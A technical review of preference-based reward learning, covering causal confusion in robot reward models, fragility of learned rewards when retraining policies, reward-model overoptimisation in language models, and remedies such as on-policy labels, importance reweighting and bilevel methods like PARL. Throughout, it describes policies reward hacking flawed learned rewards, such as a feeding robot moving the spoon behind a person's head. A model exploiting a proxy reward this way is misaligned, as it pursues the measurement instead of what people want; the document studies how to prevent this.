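On several simulated robot tasks, reward models fail on behaviour their own policies discover, even with plenty of data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested an arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get varied behaviour, they took an expert policy and replaced anything from none to all of its actions with random ones. They compared every pair among 324 trajectories and used the true reward to label the resulting 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward,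 with three random seeds each.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward | Learned return of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the reward model scores the worse policy above the better one in every task. The failure therefore comes from the reward model, not from poor policy training.

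The errors can be traced to the training data. In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions tracks the distance between them. The model learned to reward the signed difference, and the policy therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching data, fast joint movement happened to go with slightly higher reward, so the model gave joint speed a small positive weight. The policy then spun the arm far faster than it had moved in the data, and the small weight added up to a large reward. The model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the held-out comparisons, but it had no examples of a folded arm spinning at high speed.

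Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the model rewards something that accompanies success instead of success itself. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy but didn't help with feeding, where the misleading variable is relevant to the task. Missing inputs also cause failures. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, succeeding 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time.

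The usual checks do not reveal the problem either. In tests with imperfect labels, some models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than models that had trained on less data and reached 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance to the true reward for a small and a large network. The large network was closer on the reward model's training behaviour (0.21 against 0.23) but further away on the behaviour that the policy encountered (0.71 against 0.60).

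The reward model avoided this failure on one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives directly. With 7,140 comparisons the model rated the two policies about equal, and with 52,326 it correctly preferred the policy trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the reward. Learning from comparisons can therefore work, but the failures on the other tasks show that high accuracy on a large dataset is little reassurance when the task is more complicated.

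Those reward models were fully trained before policy training began. When reward learning and policy training alternate in a loop, people also compare the policy's later behaviour, and would probably notice a spoon behind the head. Even then, good behaviour from the policy doesn't prove that the learned reward is sound.

### Training a second policy on the same reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by running a loop like PEBBLE's on HalfCheetah, freezing the final reward model, and training a new policy on it from random initial weights. They call the policy inside the loop the sampler and the new one the relearner. Each loop used 2,000 scripted comparison labels in 50 rounds. The sampler trained for a fixed number of steps between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps per loop. They ran the loop ten times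 for each total and trained five relearners on each final reward model.

Training the sampler for longer raised its true return but lowered the relearners', probably because it narrowed the range of behaviour in the comparisons. With 8 million steps in total, the sampler trains for 160,000 steps between rounds and soon runs well, so almost all the comparisons show fast running. With 1 million steps, it trains for 20,000 between rounds, and the clips cover the whole range from bad to good. A relearner starts with random movement and needs a reward that guides it from there to running. The reward model from the longer run was trained on few examples of the behaviour along the way. The sampler never had to learn to run from this version of the reward model, because it had already learned with earlier versions.

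This explanation is a hypothesis, and the effect did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid world. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a grid leaves little room for partial failure, because the sampler either finds the optimal policy or fails to explore at all.

A larger grid with two rooms showed another failure. The reward was for staying in the inner room, so the data contained few visits to the outer one, and the network gave some outer states higher rewards than anything in the inner room. The sampler rarely went there and did well, but many relearners did go there, and some ended with a true return near zero. Averaging five reward models lowered the falsely high rewards and removed the failure.

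McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward can't train a new policy has learned a policy rather than a reward. This matters little to someone who only wants that one policy in that one environment, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different robot. Most papers in this field report only how well the sampler performs, so their results don't show whether the reward could train a new policy.

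More recent work suggests that the failure is avoidable, at least in some tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct an existing, faulty reward function. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance fell when the new policy trained for many more steps than the original policy had during the correction. The paper advises training a new policy for the same number of steps, which keeps optimisation to roughly the amount over which people checked the reward.

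### Overoptimisation

The same fall occurs in language models, where researchers can measure it more finely. People can't label every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a fixed "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the comparisons, a second model, the proxy, learns from them, and the gold model then measures how good the trained policy really is.

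*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises how gold reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Gold reward first rises in proportion to √K, where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, then stalls or falls while proxy reward keeps rising. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores, while policy size made little difference across the two sizes tested.

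The original work varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant, and M comparisons are available. The gain in true reward over the starting policy then cannot exceed

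$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms in the minimum limit the gain for different reasons. A policy that can move only K from its starting point can do about as well as drawing exp(K) responses and keeping the best. The best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so this gain is about σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected quality is average, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

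Extra comparisons therefore raise this limit very slowly. If p = 1, going from a thousand to a million raises it by only 38%. The rule also indicates that K, which measures how far the policy moves, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses, let the proxy pick the best of N, and looked for the N with the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M explained 99.0%, and √M only 80%. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the same proxy.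 The peak clearly grows slowly with M, but the exact formula is less certain, although √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, and the gold model stood in for people throughout.

The model also shows why the true reward falls. In the proof, the proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared gets the average. Optimising such a proxy too hard is harmless, because expected true reward and expected proxy reward stay equal and the gain levels off. A real network extrapolates where it has no data instead of returning to the average, as the feeding robot's reward did behind the person's head, and optimisation pushes the policy towards behaviour whose reward the network overestimates.

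### Labelling what the policy does now

The training loop already includes the most direct remedy, which is to have people compare clips of the new behaviour and train the reward model on their answers too. If the walker has discovered lunging, the next batch will contain lunges, and training on the new labels will lower their reward.

Tien and colleagues tried this on their robot tasks, starting with a reward model and a policy trained on the original data. In each round they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with all the original trajectories, and trained both networks further. After 50 rounds the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was still high and the policy was still poor. The method also needs many labels. Even with their smallest starting set of 40 trajectories, each round takes 445 comparisons, three times what PEBBLE's walker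 gets in a session. They call the test preliminary and don't explain why it failed. The further training may have been too brief to undo what the reward model first learned, but they did not try retraining it from scratch.

Fresh labels do not guarantee that a reward model won't fail, although nearly every successful system of this type uses them. For language models, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on updated human feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

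The timing of the labels may matter as much as their number. The loops of McKinney and colleagues all used 2,000 comparisons, and the rewards that worked best for retraining came from the loops with the least policy training between rounds. Frequent small batches require no extra labels, but somebody has to be available throughout training. They reduce the shift within a round but don't remove it, because people can judge a behaviour only after the policy has found it, which may be too late to prevent damage on a physical robot.

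### Choosing comparisons near the current policy

When labels are scarce, the algorithm can choose which pairs of clips to have labelled. Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree, one of PEBBLE's options, often beats random choice only slightly, even though these pairs should teach the model most. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this happens because the pairs that are most informative about the reward as a whole often show behaviour that the current policy has abandoned or never tried.

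One experiment illustrates this with an agent that must cross a 10 × 10 square to a goal, moving at most 1 in each direction per step. PEBBLE selected segments for comparison either at random or by disagreement among its reward models. Most of the selected segments lay outside the places that the current policy visited, so the answers improved the reward model in parts of the square that the agent was no longer crossing.

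Their algorithm, QPA, makes two changes to PEBBLE:

1. It keeps a small separate store of the most recent trajectories and draws the pairs for labelling from this store at random.
2. When the policy trains, part of each batch comes from recent experience and the rest from the whole replay buffer. The policy thus practises more where people have just given their opinion.

Neither change needs additional labels, and together they take about 20 lines of code. In the square, the agent learned faster than with either older way of choosing pairs. Hu and colleagues also report that agents needed substantially fewer labels and less experience on benchmark robot tasks. They tested whether some variety would help by drawing 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole replay buffer, but performance on the walking and running tasks got worse.

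This seems to contradict McKinney and colleagues, who found that data concentrated on the sampler's good behaviour produce rewards that fail in retraining, but the two papers measure different things. Hu and colleagues evaluate the policy trained alongside the reward, which benefits when the reward is accurate on its current behaviour. McKinney and colleagues test whether the reward can guide a policy that starts with different behaviour. QPA's rewards may well retrain badly, since the method deliberately narrows the data, so anyone who wants to keep the reward should check whether it can train a new policy.

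Labels near the current policy reduce the second bracket of the regret bound, the overrating of what the policy does. But if the best policy behaves quite differently, they don't directly reduce the first bracket, the underrating of that best policy. For example, a walker that has learned to shuffle will get very accurate rewards for shuffling, but comparisons between shuffles can't show that striding is better, so the agent has to find striding through its own exploration. The store also contains only past behaviour, so the shift within a round remains.

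### Reweighting old comparisons

Importance weighting can also make old comparisons count for more or less, depending on how typical they are of the current policy. It uses the same identity as the visit-ratio bound. An average over the new policy's behaviour equals an average over the old data when each item is weighted by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

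Ackermann and colleagues apply it to language models. The first policy, π₁, generates two responses a and b to a prompt x, and people compare them. For a later policy π_i, the weight of that comparison is

$$w(x,a,b)=\frac{\pi_i(a\mid x)\,\pi_i(b\mid x)}{\pi_1(a\mid x)\,\pi_1(b\mid x)}$$

The probabilities of the prompt and of the person's choice are the same in both cases, so they cancel. The algorithm, off-policy corrected reward modelling, runs as follows.

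1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons in the usual way and train the policy on it, here for 100,000 samples.
2. Compute the weight of every old comparison under the new policy.
3. Fit a new reward model to the same comparisons and labels, multiplying each one's loss by its weight.
4. Continue training the policy on the new reward model, with a KL penalty that now measures distance from the policy at the start of this stage instead of from π₁. Then return to step 2.

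The argument for importance weighting assumes that no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. The network therefore has to trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others, and unweighted training favours the responses π₁ tends to produce. Ackermann and colleagues show that, as a result, even unlimited comparisons of π₁'s responses need not yield the best reward model for π_i. If some setting were exactly right, unlimited data would lead to it without any weights. Importance weighting determines where a limited model is accurate, but doesn't add information.

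Their small demonstration fits this description. The policy picks a point in a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, far too few to represent all the bumps. Under standard training, the policy improved at first and then stopped improving. With two reweighted refits, it came close to the optimum.

Weighting can give the fit high variance, because if a few comparisons have enormous weights, the fit depends on those few and on any errors in their labels. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss of the weighted fit. Every term in the bound is proportional to the largest weight, W, and the terms that depend on the number of comparisons, N, shrink about as fast as 1/√N. Keeping the same guarantee therefore takes about W² times as many comparisons, or about 8,100 times as many for W = 90.

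Weights for whole responses get far larger than 90, because each token multiplies the weight by another ratio. To compress the weights in their language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues replace the probability under π₁ in the denominator with a mixture of 90% π₁ and 10% π_i, which caps the ratio at 10, and then raise the result to the power 0.001. By this formula, no comparison can count for more than 10^0.001 ≈ 1.002 times the normal amount, and a pair that the new policy is exp(100) times less likely to produce still counts for about 0.90 times that amount, so the weights are very nearly equal.

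The method nevertheless outperformed standard training. In summarising Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter model and a gold model as judge, summaries from standard training beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. One reweighted refit raised this to 71.4% and two raised it to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. The method also did better on larger models and on a chatbot task.

It is doubtful that much of that comes from the importance weights. In a test that added the changes one at a time, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit of the reward model and 71.7% with two. So with one refit, about eight of the nine points gained came from letting the policy move further, and one came from the new reward model. Each figure comes from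 a single seed, and the main results varied by two or three points between seeds. Weakening the original KL penalty did not match the full method. Still, the experiment on the plane with bumps, where Ackermann and colleagues used the uncompressed weights, is better evidence for importance weighting than the language experiments.

The method needs no extra labels, but it requires the probability that the original policy gave to each response. Developers have these probabilities only if they recorded them or kept that policy. Each refit took about 52 minutes in a run of roughly 11 hours.

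Reweighting would be harder for robots. Old segments in the walker's data come from many different policies, and a segment's weight also depends on how often each policy reaches the segment's first state, which nobody knows exactly. The ratios also multiply over 50 steps. If the current policy is just 1.2 times as likely as an old one to take each action in a segment, the segment's weight is about 9,100, and a pair of such segments has a weight of over 80 million. And if the policy has discovered something entirely new, such as lunging, that no clip in the data shows, there is no comparison to reweight.

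## Should reward learning take into account the policy that the reward will produce?

Collecting new labels, choosing them near the current policy and reweighting old ones all correct the data after the policy has changed. But the reward model causes that change, so reward learning could also account for it in advance. When PEBBLE refits the walker's reward model, it treats the comparisons as fixed, although the new reward will change the gait that people compare next. PARL, the framework of Chakraborty and colleagues, includes this effect in the reward model's loss.

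PARL is a bilevel problem, which means that the constraint of one optimisation problem is the solution of another:

$$\min_\nu\; L_{\text{up}}(\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma^1,\sigma^2\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}}\left[\ell_\nu(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(\nu)=\arg\min_\theta\,-V_{r_\nu}(\pi_\theta)$$

Here ℓ_ν is the cross-entropy loss for one labelled pair, and the lower level finds θ\*(ν), the parameters of the best-response policy for r_ν. The upper level measures how well r_ν predicts people's choices between segments of that policy's behaviour. The usual loss, L_fit, has the same form but averages over a fixed dataset, whereas in PARL changing ν changes both the predictions and the data.

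Taking the policy into account makes a difference only if the comparisons come from the policy that the reward produces. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that with a fixed set of comparisons, reward learning and policy training become separate problems. The designer can then fit the reward first and train the policy afterwards, which is the standard recipe for language models.

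### How the reward changes its own data

The gradient of PARL's loss is the sum of a fitting term and a response term:

$$\nabla_\nu L_{\text{up}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\nu \ell_\nu\right]}_{\text{fitting}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\nu\sum_{(s,a)\in\sigma^1,\sigma^2}\nabla_\nu\log\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}(a\mid s)\Big]}_{\text{response}}$$

The ordinary loop uses only the fitting term. The response term describes how a change in the reward changes the probability of each pair of segments. The derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p, so writing the term with a logarithm lets the algorithm estimate this effect from pairs that the policy already produces. The environment's probabilities drop out of this term because they don't depend on the reward.

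If a pair has a high loss, the response term changes the reward so that the best-response policy for that reward takes the actions in the pair less often. The loss therefore acts as a penalty on the policy for producing that pair.

PARL's formula assumes that compared segments start at the beginning of an episode. PEBBLE takes its 50-step segments from anywhere in an episode, so the policy also affects their starting states, an effect that the formula leaves out.

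The difficult part is the derivative of the best-response policy, since there is usually no formula for θ\*(ν). Chakraborty and colleagues obtain it by implicit differentiation:

1. At the optimum, a small change in the policy parameters doesn't change the value, so ∇_θ V = 0.
2. This must stay true when ν changes slightly and θ\* moves with it. Differentiating the equation with respect to ν gives ∇²_νθ V + ∇_ν θ\* ∇²_θ V = 0.
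3. Solving for the movement of the optimum gives

$$\nabla_\nu\theta^*(\nu)=-\,\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V\,\left(\nabla^2_\theta V\right)^{-1}$$

4. Multiplying this by ∇_θ log π gives the derivative that the response term needs.

The mixed derivative ∇²_νθ V measures how a change in the reward changes the gradient of the value with respect to the policy parameters. The matrix ∇²_θ V measures the curvature of the value in those parameters. The same change in the gradient moves the optimum further when the curvature is small.

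As a simple example, suppose the walker chooses once between striding and shuffling. It strides with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and the learned reward for striding exceeds that for shuffling by Δ. The policy also earns an entropy bonus with weight τ, which rewards randomness as in soft actor-critic. The optimum is then θ\* = Δ/τ. At that point the mixed derivative is p(1 − p) and the second derivative is −τp(1 − p), so the formula gives 1/τ, which matches the derivative of Δ/τ with respect to Δ. Without the bonus, the value keeps rising as θ grows, so no finite θ is optimal and the formula doesn't apply.

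### What the gradient costs and assumes

PARL's algorithm, A-PARL, approximates the best-response policy by updating the policy with K gradient steps on the current reward. It then computes the gradient, updates the reward once and repeats the process T times.

The inverse matrix takes the most computing resources, because it has a row and a column for every policy parameter. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, calculate that a walker policy with about 2.6 million parameters would need a matrix of about 7 × 10¹² entries. At four bytes each, the entries would take up roughly 27 terabytes, while their graphics card had 11 gigabytes of memory. An algorithm can approximate the result without storing the matrix, but each reward update then takes several extra passes through the policy's networks.

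*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with PARL, says that PARL's robot experiments relied on approximations of this kind, and that these "can be arbitrarily bad". The robot results therefore don't test the exact method that the theory describes.

In theory, the squared gradient of the upper-level loss, averaged over T reward updates, is at most a constant divided by T. Bringing this average below ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε updates. Where the gradient is zero, small changes to the reward don't improve the loss, but the reward can still be far from the best one because the loss is not convex in ν. The analysis also lets the number of policy steps, K, depend on the number of reward updates already made.

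Chakraborty and colleagues assume that every reward has exactly one optimal policy parameter and that the curvature matrix has no eigenvalue near zero. They also assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient of the policy's value is at least a fixed multiple of its shortfall from the optimum, so training cannot stall at a bad policy. They assume exact derivatives too, whereas a real agent has to estimate them from samples of behaviour. The 1/T rate is therefore measured in reward updates and does not account for how much behaviour or how many labels each update needs.

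The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition can fail even when the policy only chooses between two gaits. Without the entropy bonus, the gradient with respect to θ is Δp(1 − p). If the policy almost always shuffles, p is close to zero and so is the gradient, although the policy is missing nearly all of the gain Δ. No fixed multiple of the squared gradient bounds the missing gain for every θ, so the condition holds only if something keeps the policy from becoming nearly deterministic.

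Neural networks can violate the other assumptions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Doubling such a unit's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the policy unchanged, so the optimum is a continuous set of parameters instead of a single point. Moving along that set doesn't change the value, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the matrix has no inverse.

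### A penalty instead of a derivative

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) object in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* that a policy's return is not convex in its parameters, so a gradient computed by differentiating the best response may not be well defined. They say that PARL requires strong convexity, which somewhat overstates its assumptions. But they also doubt that the return satisfies a Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with a single constant for all policies, and the two-gait example supports that doubt.

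Their alternative treats the policy as a free variable and penalises it for being suboptimal:

$$\min_{\nu,\theta}\;L_{\text{up}}(\nu,\theta)+\lambda\left[\max_{\theta'}V_{r_\nu}(\pi_{\theta'})-V_{r_\nu}(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

The quantity in brackets is the value penalty. It is zero if π_θ is optimal for the learned reward and positive otherwise.

A finite λ leaves some suboptimality, but the designer can limit it. Let C/2 be the largest absolute value that the upper-level loss can take. An optimal policy for any reward has zero penalty, so its total loss is at most C/2. The minimum total loss is therefore also at most C/2, and since its upper-level part is at least −C/2, λ times the penalty is at most C. Choosing λ ≥ C/δ thus keeps the policy within δ of the best return under the learned reward. For example, if the cross-entropy loss never exceeds 2, then C is 4, and a λ of 40 is enough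 for a tolerance of 0.1.

The derivative of the value penalty with respect to the reward parameters needs no curvature matrix:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}}\left[\sum_h\gamma^h\,\nabla_\nu r_\nu(s_h,a_h)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_h\gamma^h\,\nabla_\nu r_\nu(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

Minimising the penalty lowers the learned reward for the best-response policy's behaviour and raises it for the behaviour of π_θ, until π_θ is nearly optimal. The penalty is a difference between two policies' values under the learned reward, whereas REBEL's "agent preference" is the value of a single policy. To avoid the matrix, the algorithm has to approximate the best-response policy again for each reward update, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The formula also requires all optimal policies for a reward to give the same derivative. An entropy bonus guarantees this by making the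 optimal policy unique.

Shen and colleagues also propose a Bellman penalty, which measures the shortfall one action at a time. In each state it compares the policy's choice of action with the best choice, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, and averages the difference over a fixed distribution of states. Without an entropy bonus, this is the average of −A\*, the negative optimal advantage from the regret model, computed for the learned reward. With a bonus of weight τ, a λ of L/√(τδ) is enough, where L limits how fast the upper-level loss can change with the policy. Making the tolerance δ a hundred times smaller thus takes a λ ten times larger. The value penalty takes a λ a hundred times larger, although its tolerance measures a different shortfall.

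Shen and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is small, up to the error in the approximate best-response policy. The number of updates needed grows in proportion to λ/ε because a larger penalty requires smaller steps. Requiring a more nearly optimal policy therefore slows training. The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it does not apply to the walker.

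The experiments tested the method on three Atari video games, using the game's score to label pairs of segments. The baseline was Christiano and colleagues' algorithm, which ignores how the policy responds to the learned reward. On *Seaquest* the two methods ended at a similar level, but the baseline was less stable during training. On *BeamRider* and *MsPacman* the penalty method earned more true reward than the baseline and performed comparably to an agent trained directly on the game's score. This is direct evidence that accounting for the policy can help, but three games are a small sample, and the experiments don't show which part of the new algorithm produced the gain.

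### Solving the policy problem with a formula

With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy for a reward has a known form, the Boltzmann policy. It takes an action with probability exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/τ), where Q and V are the optimal values including the bonus. The curvature matrix then becomes unnecessary, because

$$\nabla_\nu\log\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\nabla_\nu Q(s,a)-\nabla_\nu V(s)\right]$$

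The derivative of Q is the expected discounted sum of reward derivatives from taking the action and then following the policy. An algorithm can therefore estimate it like an ordinary value, with the reward's derivative in place of the reward. Saxena and colleagues use this method in their algorithm, approximate hypergradient optimisation (AHO).

The formula is exact only if the policy network can represent the Boltzmann policy. Otherwise it has an error that further training doesn't remove. Saxena and colleagues don't assume that the optimal policy is unique overall, but they keep the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for the policy's training. Their guarantee for AHO also requires the curvature matrix to be invertible at the solutions the algorithm visits, even though AHO never computes the inverse.

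Their analysis, unlike PARL's, counts samples of behaviour. The number grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε³ for an earlier penalty method by Gaur and colleagues (2025). Making ε ten times smaller therefore multiplies the number of samples by 100 instead of 1,000.

AHO also earned more true reward than the method of Gaur and colleagues on the walker's walking task and on a running task with a simulated cheetah. Each run used 500 comparisons from a scripted teacher and 500,000 steps of experience, and the results are averages over five random seeds. The experiment did not include an ordinary loop such as PEBBLE as a baseline, so it shows that one bilevel method can outperform another, but not that the response term improves on ignoring the policy's response. The algorithm also chose pairs on which its reward models disagreed, although the formula assumes pairs drawn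 directly from the policy. With τ = 100, the response term has only a hundredth of the weight it would have at τ = 1.

For language models, the one-step formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, with its factor of exp(r/β), solves the lower level. Rearranging it for the reward gives

$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where x is the prompt, a is the response and Z(x) makes the policy's probabilities sum to 1. Z(x) cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. Substituting the formula into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a loss for the policy alone. This is how direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. Ding and colleagues apply the same substitution to PARL's problem, where the responses come from the policy in training. The gradient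 is then DPO's plus a response term, and the lower level disappears.

One variant adds responses from the model being trained and has a separate reward model label them. Another has the model label its own responses, using the preferences that its own probabilities imply. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO produced answers that beat the dataset's preferred answers 39.1% of the time. The figure was 47.2% with labels from the reward model and 50.4% with the model's own labels. On the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, the corresponding figures were 34.2%, 42.3% and 46.7%. In tests on a smaller model, training with the reward model took 189% longer than DPO, and training with self-labelling took 86% longer.

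These variants change both the data and the gradient, so the gains over DPO could come mostly from fresh responses, which help even without a response term. Ding and colleagues also found that self-labelled training became unstable when they drew more than 30% of the data from the model or gave the added gradient terms a weight above 0.4.

### Predictable labels and good behaviour

A more basic question is whether PARL's upper-level loss is the right thing to minimise, since it measures how predictable people's choices are rather than how good the behaviour is. The argument below is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

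If people judge a pair of clips 55 to 45, even a perfect reward model has an expected loss of about 0.69 on that pair. If they judge it 95 to 5, the minimum is about 0.20. With a fixed dataset, this minimum is the same for every reward model because they are all evaluated on the same pairs. In PARL, the reward influences which pairs appear, so it can achieve a lower loss by leading to behaviour that is easier to judge.

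Suppose the walker can walk steadily or lunge. A lunge succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a fall. The true reward is 2.94 for a steady walk or a successful lunge and 0 for a fall, so people prefer either one to a fall 95% of the time. The optimal policy walks steadily. All its clips are equally good, so people have no reason to prefer one to another, and the loss on pairs of them is 0.69.

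Suppose a learned reward scores lunges and falls correctly but gives steady walking only 1. Lunging has an average reward of 1.47, so the best-response policy lunges. Half of its pairs show one success and one fall, which people judge easily, and the average loss is 0.45. PARL's loss is therefore lower for this wrong reward than for the true one. The error about steady walking does not raise the loss because this policy never walks steadily.

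The bias can occur without any error about unseen behaviour. In the earlier choice between striding and shuffling, suppose that τ = 1, people prefer striding 95 to 5, and two clips of the same gait are a tie. The true difference in reward is then about 2.94.

| | True reward | Reward that minimises PARL's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for striding minus reward for shuffling | 2.94 | 1.16 |
| How often the best-response policy strides | 95% | 76% |
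| Share of pairs that show one of each gait | 10% | 36% |
| PARL's loss | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The smaller difference predicts people's choices less accurately, but it makes the policy shuffle more, which produces more pairs that are easy to judge. With enough comparisons between the gaits, the ordinary loss would give a difference of 2.94. PARL's loss leads to the wrong answer here even though the reward model can represent the true reward exactly and has unlimited data.

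A perfect scripted teacher always gives the same pair the same label, so its labels have no unavoidable loss. But if the reward model's outputs have a fixed range, as in PEBBLE, pairs with a small difference in true reward still tend to have a higher loss than pairs with a large difference. The incentive to produce easily judged pairs can therefore remain.

Ding and colleagues describe much the same effect in SAIL and consider it an advantage. They write that the response term makes the model's responses as diverse as possible, which makes exploration efficient. Varied pairs are more informative while the reward is still uncertain. However, the same parameters determine both which pairs appear and how the final policy behaves, so the variety remains once the reward is known. A separate exploration phase, like PEBBLE's first 10,000 steps, provides varied clips without this side effect.

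When a model labels its own responses, its expected loss is the uncertainty of its own predictions, so it can also reach a low loss by becoming more certain, whether or not it is right. SAIL limits this by mixing the model's labels with preferences from the original dataset.

Subtracting the unavoidable part of the loss would remove the bias towards easily judged pairs. The true reward would then have a loss of zero whatever its policy did. But designers would need several labels for each pair to know how evenly people split on it. The mistaken reward in the lunging example would also have a loss of zero, since it is right about everything its policy does. Old comparisons between steady walks and falls would expose that mistake, because people prefer the steady walk 95% of the time and the mistaken reward predicts 73%. PEBBLE keeps such comparisons in its dataset, while PARL's loss, taken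 literally, drops them once the policy has changed.

### Adding demonstrations

Reward learning can take the policy into account without making the data depend on it. Li and colleagues keep the set of comparisons fixed and add demonstrations of the behaviour that people want. Their upper-level loss is the usual misfit to the comparisons plus a term for how unlikely the demonstrations are under the best-response policy. The demonstrations don't change with the reward, so reward learning cannot lower the loss by making the data easier to fit.

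The policy again has a KL penalty, and this makes the gradient of the demonstration term simple. Apart from a constant factor, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\left[\nabla_\nu R_\nu\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\nabla_\nu R_\nu\right]$$

where R_ν is the summed learned reward. Each update lowers the reward for what the policy does and raises it for what the demonstrator did, and the two effects balance when the policy matches the demonstrator. In the two-gait example, a demonstrator who follows the true reward with the same amount of randomness strides 95% of the time. The demonstration term is then lowest at a difference of 2.94, the true value.

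The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward, without inverting a matrix. Li and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls as 1/√K over K rounds.

They also explain why learning from both sources at once can be better than using them in turn. Suppose 900 of 1,000 demonstrations show striding, but only one of ten comparisons favours it, perhaps through careless answers. The standard recipe for language models is to imitate the demonstrations first, which gives odds of 9 to 1 for striding, and then to train on a reward learned from the comparisons, which multiplies those odds by 1/9. The final policy therefore strides half the time. The joint method weights each source by its amount of data, and its policy strides (900 + 1)/(1,000 + 10) ≈ 89% of the time.

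In tests on language models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the joint method scored higher than the standard recipe according to a separate reward model. On simulated robots, imitation gave a good starting policy, which the standard recipe failed to improve, while the joint method produced a high-quality policy. These results support using demonstrations in reward learning, but they don't test PARL's response term, because the preference comparisons did not change with the policy. The joint method also needs someone who can perform the task. A person can judge a walker's gait without being able to control its six joints, so demonstrations may not be available for such tasks.

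## What happens when the policy's own expected return is added to the reward-learning loss?

Designers can also bring the policy into reward learning without demonstrations, by adding the policy's expected return to the loss. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this for robots in REBEL (first version December 2023). They wanted a substitute for the KL penalty because a robot learning to walk has no good pretrained policy to stay near.

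With its signs converted, the loss in the first version is

$$L(\nu)=L_{\text{fit}}(\nu)-\lambda\,V_{r_\nu}(\pi_k)$$

Here π_k is the current policy, trained on the previous reward model. Minimising this loss raises π_k's return under the new reward. A term that raises this return is optimistic, and one that lowers it is pessimistic.

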